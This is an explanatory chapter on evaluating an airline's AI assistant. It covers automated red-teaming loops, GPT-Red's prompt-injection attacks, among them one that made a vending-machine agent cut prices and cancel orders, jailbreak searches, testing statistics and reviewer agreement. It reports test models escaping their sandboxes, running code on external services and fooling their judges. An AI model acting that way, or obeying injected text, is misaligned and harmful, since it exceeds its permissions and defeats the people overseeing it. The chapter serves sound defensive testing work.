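1. An attacker model receives the goal and a description of the assistant, and writes a message.
2. The target, here the airline's assistant, replies and may use its tools.
3. A judge scores the result against the goal.
4. The attacker model reads the reply and the score, then revises its message or continues the conversation.

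The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out. If the airline chose 20 goals, 50 fresh starts per goal and up to ten rounds per start, the assistant would receive up to 10,000 messages. Each round uses the attacker, the target and usually a judge model, so the campaign could need 30,000 model calls. These figures are assumed. A loop of this size could run overnight, while the four human testers would need two weeks to make 2,400 attempts.

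Microsoft's PyRIT is open-source software that supplies parts for such loops, including collections of prompts, converters that put a prompt into another encoding, ready-made attack strategies and scorers for the results. The tester chooses the goal and combines the parts. Attacks are easy to repeat, so the tester can also estimate how often one works. The attacker can be a version of a powerful model without its usual restrictions, presumably because an ordinary model would often refuse the job. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a tool this powerful can also do harm.

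The judge is often the weakest part of the loop. Automated scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Microsoft's testers found it less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, and used human experts there. An attacker model that learns from its scores may also learn to fool the judge without defeating the target. OpenAI changed the grading in some of its test environments partly to prevent this. For refunds, the airline can use a program instead of a judge model to check whether the simulated payment system recorded a payment. It would still need a judge model to decide whether a vague reply had revealed a passenger's destination, and people would have to check some of those decisions.

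Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses a similar loop to look for any kind of bad behaviour, including behaviour no attacker asked for. A tester writes a short scenario, an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception. Anthropic used Petri to compare its models with other developers' models. The airline could write a scenario in which the assistant can calm an angry passenger by lying about why the flight is late.

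Early automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, according to OpenAI's 2024 post *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) addressed this by splitting the job in two. They had a model generate many different goals, then used automatically generated rewards to train an attacker to reach them. The airline can do the first part without any training by giving the loop a long, varied list of goals instead of one broad instruction.

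### GPT-Red and training by self-play

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained to find prompt injections. The training used self-play, in which models compete and learn from the rewards they receive. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they could not win by refusing every request. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks, whereas an attacker that trains against one fixed opponent tends to learn that opponent's particular flaws.

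Each training scenario specified what GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs. By the end of training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it releases.

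OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user tries to override the system's instructions. OpenAI also checked that the model had not become more resistant merely by refusing more requests or losing ability.

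The 0.05% measures how well Sol resists the attacker whose attacks it trained on. Other attackers may do much better. OpenAI also reports results for 1,810 prompt injections hidden in outside material, from the outside testing firm Gray Swan. With 15 attempts at each scenario, these attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% against its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The two tests use different kinds of attack and allow different numbers of attempts, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much training on GPT-Red made Sol look safer in the first test. It does show that a developer shouldn't rely on the attacker used in training to measure a model's safety.

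GPT-Red has also attacked a system much like the airline's, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI let GPT-Red refine its attacks on a simulated copy before using them on the real agent. The attacks achieved all three goals OpenAI had set: the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The airline's assistant has similar powers over bookings and refunds, so someone with access to a comparable attacker could try the same things on it.

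### The search for universal jailbreaks

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It measured this time in A100 equivalents, where each hour represents an hour's work by one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2020. The search would have taken a single A100 about 80 years, or a thousand of them about a month. The methods included reinforcement learning and programs that repeatedly adjusted an input to make it more effective.

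OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can each take hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely impaired the model. When the safeguards could block it, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate fell to zero. That result applies only to this jailbreak, and finding others may require another search.

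For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports 200,000 hours for one measured portion of its automated red teaming. This figure counts only the computing used by the model under attack, and leaves out both the attackers' computing and the rest of the work, so the smaller number doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less. OpenAI also says that better attackers such as GPT-Red now get more out of each hour.

Anthropic measures its automated campaigns differently. Its attackers had up to 400 turns to get help with a cyberattack and could return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked them. They succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. Anthropic cautions that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. The two companies' figures can't be converted into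 each other, so an airline choosing between the suppliers couldn't use them to decide which model is harder to break.

### What people and machines each find

In the most direct comparison, OpenAI rebuilt a set of prompt-injection scenarios from an earlier public challenge and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

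The difference is large, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself, using its own attacker on an internal copy of the challenge. The measure was also how many scenarios an attacker broke at least once, which favours a machine that can keep trying. Somebody had already written the scenarios and goals, so the comparison doesn't show which attacker would be better at thinking of them.

The tests of GPT-5.6 show that a huge automated search can miss weaknesses that a skilled outside team finds quickly. Despite OpenAI's automated search, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The institute's testers could see the filters' decisions and the monitor's reasoning, and they may have automated some of the work, so this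 was not a clean comparison of manual and automated testing.

GPT-6 Astra's tests had the opposite outcome. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, while OpenAI's internal search found new ones that got the model to help write attack code. The internal attackers had an advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies of its safeguards. OpenAI may also have counted milder jailbreaks in the internal search than for the firms. The two cases suggest that access and fresh ideas matter at least as much as whether the attacker is a person or a program.

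People still have the advantage when nobody has defined the harm yet. Bullwinkel and colleagues wondered whether a persuasive model could run scams, so they connected one to speech software and built a system that could talk a victim through a fraud. PyRIT could have varied the script, but a person had to come up with the idea. Human testers can also tell when a reply would be cruel in one setting and harmless in another. At an OpenAI Forum event in 2024, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI called people essential for identifying new risks. GPT-Red has since discovered at least one new class of attack, so machines now invent techniques too, but OpenAI still defined what counted as a success.

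For the airline, the two kinds of testing work best when they alternate. Its fraud investigator might discover that the assistant relaxes its checks when a customer claims to be a travel agent. The loop could try that claim in 500 wordings and in every language the airline sells in. The investigator would then read the successful attempts, decide which would fool a real company, and perhaps notice another pattern worth trying.

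### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent under test can do real damage if its tools work. During 2026, some agents reached systems that were not part of the exercise. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol an impossible task, the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. An outside partner spotted this during testing, and Anthropic rated it low severity.

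OpenAI tightened its controls after a more serious incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident centred on difficult exercises from a hacking benchmark. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes such as stricter isolation and monitoring of the agents' full activity, including their reasoning. The monitoring alerts staff who can stop a run. OpenAI also paused any work that did not yet meet the new rules.

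The airline's version would be smaller. Its engineers would fill a copy of the booking database with invented passengers and connect it to a simulated payment system. They would block outgoing email and internet traffic, and use passwords that work only inside the test. Someone should also try to break out of the test environment before the attacks begin, because a setting that looks closed in the documentation may be open in practice. This preparation takes staff time even if the attacks run automatically. The copy also has to be realistic enough that the model doesn't identify it as a test.

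### Whether red teaming is only a show

Feffer and colleagues warn that when companies or regulators present red teaming as the answer to every risk, it comes close to "security theater", meaning visible precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. A 2023 US presidential order called for red teaming but didn't specify who should do it, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the threat was often described as vaguely as "harmful" behaviour, and only half of the organisers published specific examples of what the testers found.

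CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached similar conclusions in 2025 after a workshop with participants from government, universities and companies. The participants agreed that the field had no established best practices. CSET notes that testers can prove that a weakness exists but not that none remain, so a result describes only one version under particular conditions. The public may hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe.

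These objections are strongest against a company that announces it has done red teaming and discloses little else. Feffer and colleagues could judge only what was public, and they accept that companies may do effective work privately. Disclosure has also improved in some respects since their study. OpenAI published what access it gave testers, the success rate of its best attack before and after repairs, and an unfavorable result, the UK institute's success in every round. Outsiders can also compare such reports, as the Centre for AI Security and Safety did in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which examines how transparent and verifiable the documents are.

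A harder objection is that a bad result may not stop a release. OpenAI fixed the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute had reported and released GPT-5.6, although the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI's defence is that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so the aim is to make them slow and expensive to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues take the same view, citing theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. The aim is reasonable, but if experts with special access can find a universal jailbreak within hours, the company should say how long it expects an attacker without that access to need, and how short a time would have stopped the release.

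CSET also argues that red teaming only measures security and doesn't improve it. That was fair when a campaign ended with a report, but OpenAI now trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, which improves their resistance. CSET's suggestions would make the measurement more useful. Testers could attack a version without safeguards alongside the protected one, to see how much difference the safeguards make. They could also measure how much they have to change a successful prompt before it works on the next version.

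Feffer and colleagues list questions to settle before, during and after a campaign, including what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for repairs. The airline can answer the most important ones on one page before the testers start. It might decide that any repeatable way of getting another passenger's itinerary blocks the release, but that a trick that gets someone a $20 voucher doesn't. The page should also name the person who can enforce the decision. If the managers can't think of any finding that would make them postpone the launch, they are paying for testing that is only for show.

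## How many tests are enough

Suppose the airline's team runs 3,000 varied conversations with the assistant, and it never reveals an itinerary to the wrong person. Leaks could still occur after release, when the assistant is assumed to handle 400,000 conversations in its first month, more than 130 times as many. Whether 3,000 is enough depends on how many leaks a month the airline could tolerate.

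### The rule of three

Call the true failure rate p. Each test then passes with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the team would have to be to see no failures. Statisticians usually draw the line where a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

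(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The approximation works well for more than about 30 tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The table applies the rule to the airline's assumed 400,000 conversations a month. The last column gives the chance that n tests produce at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, if the true failure rate p is 8.6 per 100,000. OpenAI forecast that rate for harassment by replaying past conversations.

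| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Monthly failures this still allows | Chance of seeing a failure with a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 4,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 400 | 23% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 4 | Almost 100% |

The clean run of 3,000 conversations therefore still allows 400 leaks a month. The true number may be zero, but the test can't tell the two apart. A team that runs 3,000 tests would also miss the harassment failure about three times out of four, and would need about 35,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. (OpenAI counted replies, so each of these tests is a single reply.)

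The airline can also use the rule to plan how many tests to run, by dividing three times its monthly traffic, or 1.2 million, by the number of failures it could accept each month. If it could accept 400 clumsy seat assignments, 3,000 clean tests are enough. If it could accept only one leaked itinerary, it needs 1.2 million clean tests, or three months of traffic. No airline will run that many before a release, so for this failure it should add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model, such as a second identity check in the booking system.

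Drug companies have the same problem when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require them to use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk. They can also apply it to a subgroup of patients, using the subgroup's size as n. If 60 of the airline's 3,000 test conversations were about flying after an illness or operation, the upper limit for those conversations is 3/60, or 5%. At the same share of real traffic, 8,000 passengers a month would ask such questions, and all 400 failures could occur in their conversations.

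*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that finding no adverse events doesn't prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. The airline should ask the same about its own tests, because if an automated judge misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

### Error bars when a few tests fail

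If two of the 3,000 conversations fail, the observed rate is 0.067%, or 267 failures a month. That estimate needs an error bar. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate, p, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of conversations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged developers to report standard errors with their scores. At the time, developers commonly bolded the highest score without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

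The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions but object to its use on small ones. When a test finds no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and suggests complete certainty. In their simulations of small benchmarks with known true scores, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and were less reliable with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that standard software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval.

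For two failures in 3,000 conversations, the usual formula gives a range from minus 103 to 636 failures a month, while the Wilson interval runs from 73 to 971. So even 3,000 tests can be a small sample if they contain only a couple of failures, and the airline should use the Wilson interval for any rare fault.

### Comparing two versions

It takes far more tests to find out whether a new version fails more often than the old one. One example is the rise OpenAI forecast in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. To plan a test for a difference like this, a team chooses two error rates. With a 5% significance level, it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. With 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of samples needed from each version is then about:

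n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With 0.0005 and 0.0007 as the two failure rates, n is about 235,000 tests of each version. That is about 40 times the 6,000 tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure at the lower rate. In 235,000 replies, the old version would produce about 118 failures and the new one about 165, a gap of 47. Chance alone makes this gap vary by about 17 in either direction. With a smaller sample, the real difference between the versions would be hard to distinguish from chance.

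OpenAI used a looser standard for its own comparison. It set the significance level at 10% and didn't correct for testing many categories of failure. Across ten categories where nothing had changed, such a test would produce up to one false alarm on average, so one of the two significant changes OpenAI found could well be noise. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that corrects for every comparison a team made, including those it might prefer not to report. A stricter standard requires more samples.

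Large differences take far fewer conversations to detect. By the same formula, the airline could tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5% with about 4,700 conversations per version. It can often manage with fewer by giving both versions the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt, so that neither benefits from an easier set. By Miller's formula, this pairing halves the required number of questions if the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. If the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benchmark needs about 730 independent questions to detect a difference of three percentage points. (Miller gives a reduction of a third and 969 questions for this example, but those figures contain an arithmetic error.) For rare faults, pairing will probably reduce the number only slightly unless both versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

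### Tests that resemble each other

All these calculations assume that the tests are independent, but automated tests often aren't. An attacker model can rewrite one refund request in 50 ways, but if the assistant handles the first wording correctly, it will probably handle most of the others correctly too. The team therefore learns little more from the 50 tests than it would from one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this loss on a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a model on them. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the draw was ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% error bars were about as wide in both cases, so in the second case they contained the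 true score only 51% of the time.

Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of tests from each source, and ρ measures how similar the results from one source are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent tests that would be equally informative.

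Suppose the airline's 3,000 conversations consist of 60 situations in 50 wordings each. If ρ is about 0.74, as in Qiu's maths problems, the design effect is 37 and the 3,000 conversations give about as much information as 80 independent ones. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 15,000 failures a month, compared with 400 in the simple calculation. In SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, results for tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, with a typical ρ of 0.034. With that value, the airline's bound would be about 1,070 failures a month.

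The airline can't estimate its own ρ from a run without failures, because it has no failures to compare. Qiu estimated it from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. The airline could use failures from an earlier version of the assistant in the same way. Without such data, it should count only situations and ignore the extra wordings. Sixty situations with no failures give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, or 20,000 failures a month. The team therefore gains far more from writing new situations than from rewording old ones.

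Translations cause the same problem. Miller found that the correct standard error was almost twice the simple one on a benchmark with the same 250 maths questions in ten languages. It was three times the simple one on a benchmark with many questions about each reading passage.

### Real customers and attackers

The rule of three limits the failure rate only for the kind of conversation the team tested. Suppose the tests include no questions about group bookings, but 1% of real customers ask one and the assistant always answers incorrectly. The airline would have 4,000 failures a month, and another 30,000 tests of the same kind would not reveal any of them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that changes in use can make a seemingly negligible failure common, even when nobody intends it.

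Attackers cause a larger error because they don't choose their messages at random. A failure that would occur once in ten million ordinary conversations can occur every day after someone posts the right wording on a travel forum. If a trick succeeds once in 1,000 tries, 3,000 tries give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success, and a program can easily send 3,000 messages. The airline should therefore never combine random tests and attacks into one failure rate. For attacks, it should report how many attempts its testers made, what access they had and how long the first success took.

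### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test normally records whether one reply was acceptable. But replies vary from run to run, so a prompt that gets a refusal today may have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer. To learn more from each test prompt, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this chance either by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A 1% chance is a warning even if the team has seen no harmful replies.

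Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger set will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues take the ten prompts in a small test set that are most likely to produce a harmful response, and extrapolate from their probabilities to a larger set. The trend follows a power law, so each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability moves closer to zero by the same proportion.

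Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 0.1% chance of making the airline's assistant reveal an itinerary, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the second is a third closer to zero. If the logarithm moves another third closer to zero with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 13% for the worst of 100,000. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a team could anticipate leaks before seeing one.

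The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

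A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and for the airline it could be the difference between 4 leaks a month and 40. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out replies that give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the method's predictions of when the worst prompt would have more than an even chance of succeeding were correct 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. The forecasts cover more prompts of the same kind, so they help with scale but not with the missing group bookings or the forum post.

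Other methods make a rare failure happen more often, then correct the estimate to account for this. In importance sampling, testers sample from an altered model that is more likely to fail. If it writes a harmful reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses this approach and explains its main weakness. If the altered model rarely produces one of the original's failures, the correction for that failure becomes very large and can make the estimate unreliable.

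In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model but devote more of the sampling to half-finished replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. They identify these replies from the model's internal activity, which an airline that rents its model from a supplier usually can't see. Some methods search for inputs that trigger the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that, for the rarest failures, one such method often finds no such inputs and returns an estimate of zero, which a team could easily mistake for evidence that the failure doesn't happen.

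### Running the same task again

Running one task repeatedly adds little information about the overall failure rate, but it shows whether the assistant is reliable on that task. In an early τ-bench result, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when all eight runs had to succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that still report only the single-run success rate, often based on just one run.

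The paper defines two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves every time. If the chance of success on a task is q, an agent solves it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and every time with probability qᵏ. An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k is the right measure for attacks. The airline needs a high pass^k for a routine request that thousands of customers will make.

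Newer agents still score much lower when they must succeed on every run. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. A simulated customer reveals some facts only when the agent asks for them, and programs check the company's records afterwards for missing, wrong or unauthorised changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single runs and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. The gap between them grew from 9 percentage points to 30, so an airline that looked only at single runs would underestimate how much less reliable Kimi-K3 is.

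GPT-5.4 did best on the 104 travel-booking tasks, which come closest to the airline's work, succeeding in 68.1% of single runs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 50.0%, with a standard error of 4.4 points. Li and colleagues calculated that error by treating the 20 runs of each task as a group. Treating all 2,080 runs as independent would have wrongly reduced it to 1.1 points.

An agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 tests of a task may still be unreliable. The exact version of the rule of three, which is more accurate for so few tests, allows a failure rate of up to 14%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that seeing no successes doesn't mean the true chance of success is zero, so 20 failed attacks don't prove that an attack can't work.

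How many times to repeat each task depends on what the team wants to know. In an example from Miller with questions of widely varying difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still adds variation. To estimate an overall failure rate, the airline should spend its budget on new situations. Long series of repeats multiply the computing bill, so it should save them for a few actions, such as refunds and cancellations, that have to work every time.

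### How much computing each test allows

A test of an agent also needs a stopping point. Testers usually limit the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and count a task as failed when the agent reaches the limit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) raised these limits to see how much they affected the results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its short hacking tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

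AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete with an 80% chance of success, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit can also make progress look slower than it is.

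The effect of raising the token limit varies a lot between subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on difficult maths problems by an average of 11.7 points, though the gain differed widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On medical conversations, a far larger limit added only 0.3 points, as did almost doubling an already high limit on one coding benchmark. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

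These experiments also let the model submit answers repeatedly, and counted a task as solved if any answer was correct. That method is useful for estimating what a determined attacker might achieve, but it is a poor guide to customer service, where a passenger acts on the first answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs where the model didn't learn whether its answers were right, scores fell on most benchmarks.

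The airline should therefore use different limits for its two kinds of test. For ordinary conversations, the assistant should have the same limit as it will have after release. For simulated attacks, the limit should reflect the resources a real attacker would have. The attack loop in the airline's plan stops after ten rounds, so an attack that would succeed in round eleven is recorded as a failure. The team can check for this by plotting the number of successful attacks against the number of rounds. If the curve is still rising at round ten, the loop stopped too early.

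## Manual review of what the system produced

The airline now has thousands of transcripts to check for failures. A program can judge some of the refund cases, but the rest need manual review, in which people read the outputs and decide whether they are acceptable. Every failure rate depends on these decisions. If two reviewers define failure differently, one may count two failures in the same 3,000 conversations where the other counts six.

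### Writing a rubric and trying it out

A good rubric consists of questions that two reviewers working independently would answer the same way. Reviewers can answer "Did the assistant promise a refund that the fare rules don't allow?" by looking up the rules, whereas their answers to "Was the assistant helpful about the refund?" depend partly on taste.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) took on a harder subject, chatbots' replies to users with psychosis. With help from clinical psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply validates the user's delusion or fails to suggest professional help. They avoided a rating scale partly because an earlier study with a ten-point scale had found very little agreement between automated judges and people. A scale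 can record small differences between replies, but reviewers then have to agree on what separates a six from a seven.

Two people then label the same sample without conferring. The first sample can be small, because its purpose is to find faults in the rubric. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 examples to find ambiguous wording and missing rules before the main labelling began. The airline should include conversations that somebody already suspects are failures, rather than pick all 50 at random. If one conversation in 1,000 is a failure, a random 50 has only a 5% chance of containing any, and the reviewers would have almost nothing to disagree about.

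### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers can have a high agreement rate mostly by chance. Suppose they read the same 100 conversations and each marks ten as failures, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 90 conversations, five that both marked as failures and 85 that neither did. If each had marked ten at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82).

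Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, researchers call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". The two raters in Reese and colleagues' study reached 0.80 over 448 judgements. The airline's reviewers reached 0.44, and they aren't ready to label anything a release depends on, since each would pass half of what the other calls a failure.

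Kappa can mislead when failures are rare. If two reviewers read 1,000 conversations and each marks one as a failure, but they choose different ones, they agree on 99.8% of the sample, yet kappa is about zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, one automated judge had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds that hardly ever occurred. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports that a model agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of counselling replies, with a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. The airline should measure agreement on a sample with plenty of failures and report the counts next to the kappa. It can't use the same sample to estimate how often failures happen.

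### Settling disputes and relabelling

The reviewers next go through their disagreements together. Sometimes one of them missed a sentence, but more often the rubric is unclear. Suppose the assistant wrote "you should be able to get your money back", and only one reviewer counted this as a promise. The team could add a rule that a promise is anything a reasonable customer would rely on when cancelling. The reviewers then relabel the whole sample, because labels made under the old and new rules can't be combined. They should also measure agreement again on some new conversations, since they remember the answers to the old ones.

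*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes this cycle as normal practice in labelling projects, and prefers rewriting the guidelines to retraining the annotators when agreement is low. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), two annotators with chemistry backgrounds agreed on 83% of their first labels for 166 tutoring messages. They discussed their disagreements, sharpened the definitions and gave the revised definitions to a model, which eventually reached an average kappa of 0.86 with human labels. Two people still checked every label the model assigned.

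Reviewers will sometimes disagree whatever the rubric. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians judged the same 50 answers and reached a kappa of only 0.47. The author attributes part of this to the uneven mix of labels, but an alternative measure less sensitive to the mix gave only 0.50. The author agreed much better with one of the two clinicians (0.88), so a "consensus" could have come out differently with the other clinician. For the worst outcomes, the airline could decide beforehand that a conversation counts as a failure if either reviewer says so, until a third person has looked at it.

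### Why the criteria change as people read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people can't finish a rubric before they start reading outputs. In the study, nine practitioners graded the output of a system that extracts names from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift" and saw two forms of it.

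Participants added criteria when they met new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the system's outputs they wanted to require this only of most names. One of the two also mentioned twice that they were giving a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. The study was small, with nine people in short sessions, and their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt that they would have, because the criteria were changing in response to the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs.

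Adding a criterion is a discovery, much like finding a harm that no benchmark covered, but relaxing one because the system keeps failing it lowers the standard to fit the product. The airline could let reviewers add criteria freely but require approval from someone outside the project before they relax one.

Later researchers have tried to build tools that account for criteria drift, although *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) notes that many tools still require users to state their criteria at the start. *RubricCraft* (2026) uses differences between several attempts at the same task instead of the user's grades. The airline could similarly send the assistant one refund question 20 times. If the assistant offers a voucher in some replies and cash in others, the rubric needs a rule about vouchers.

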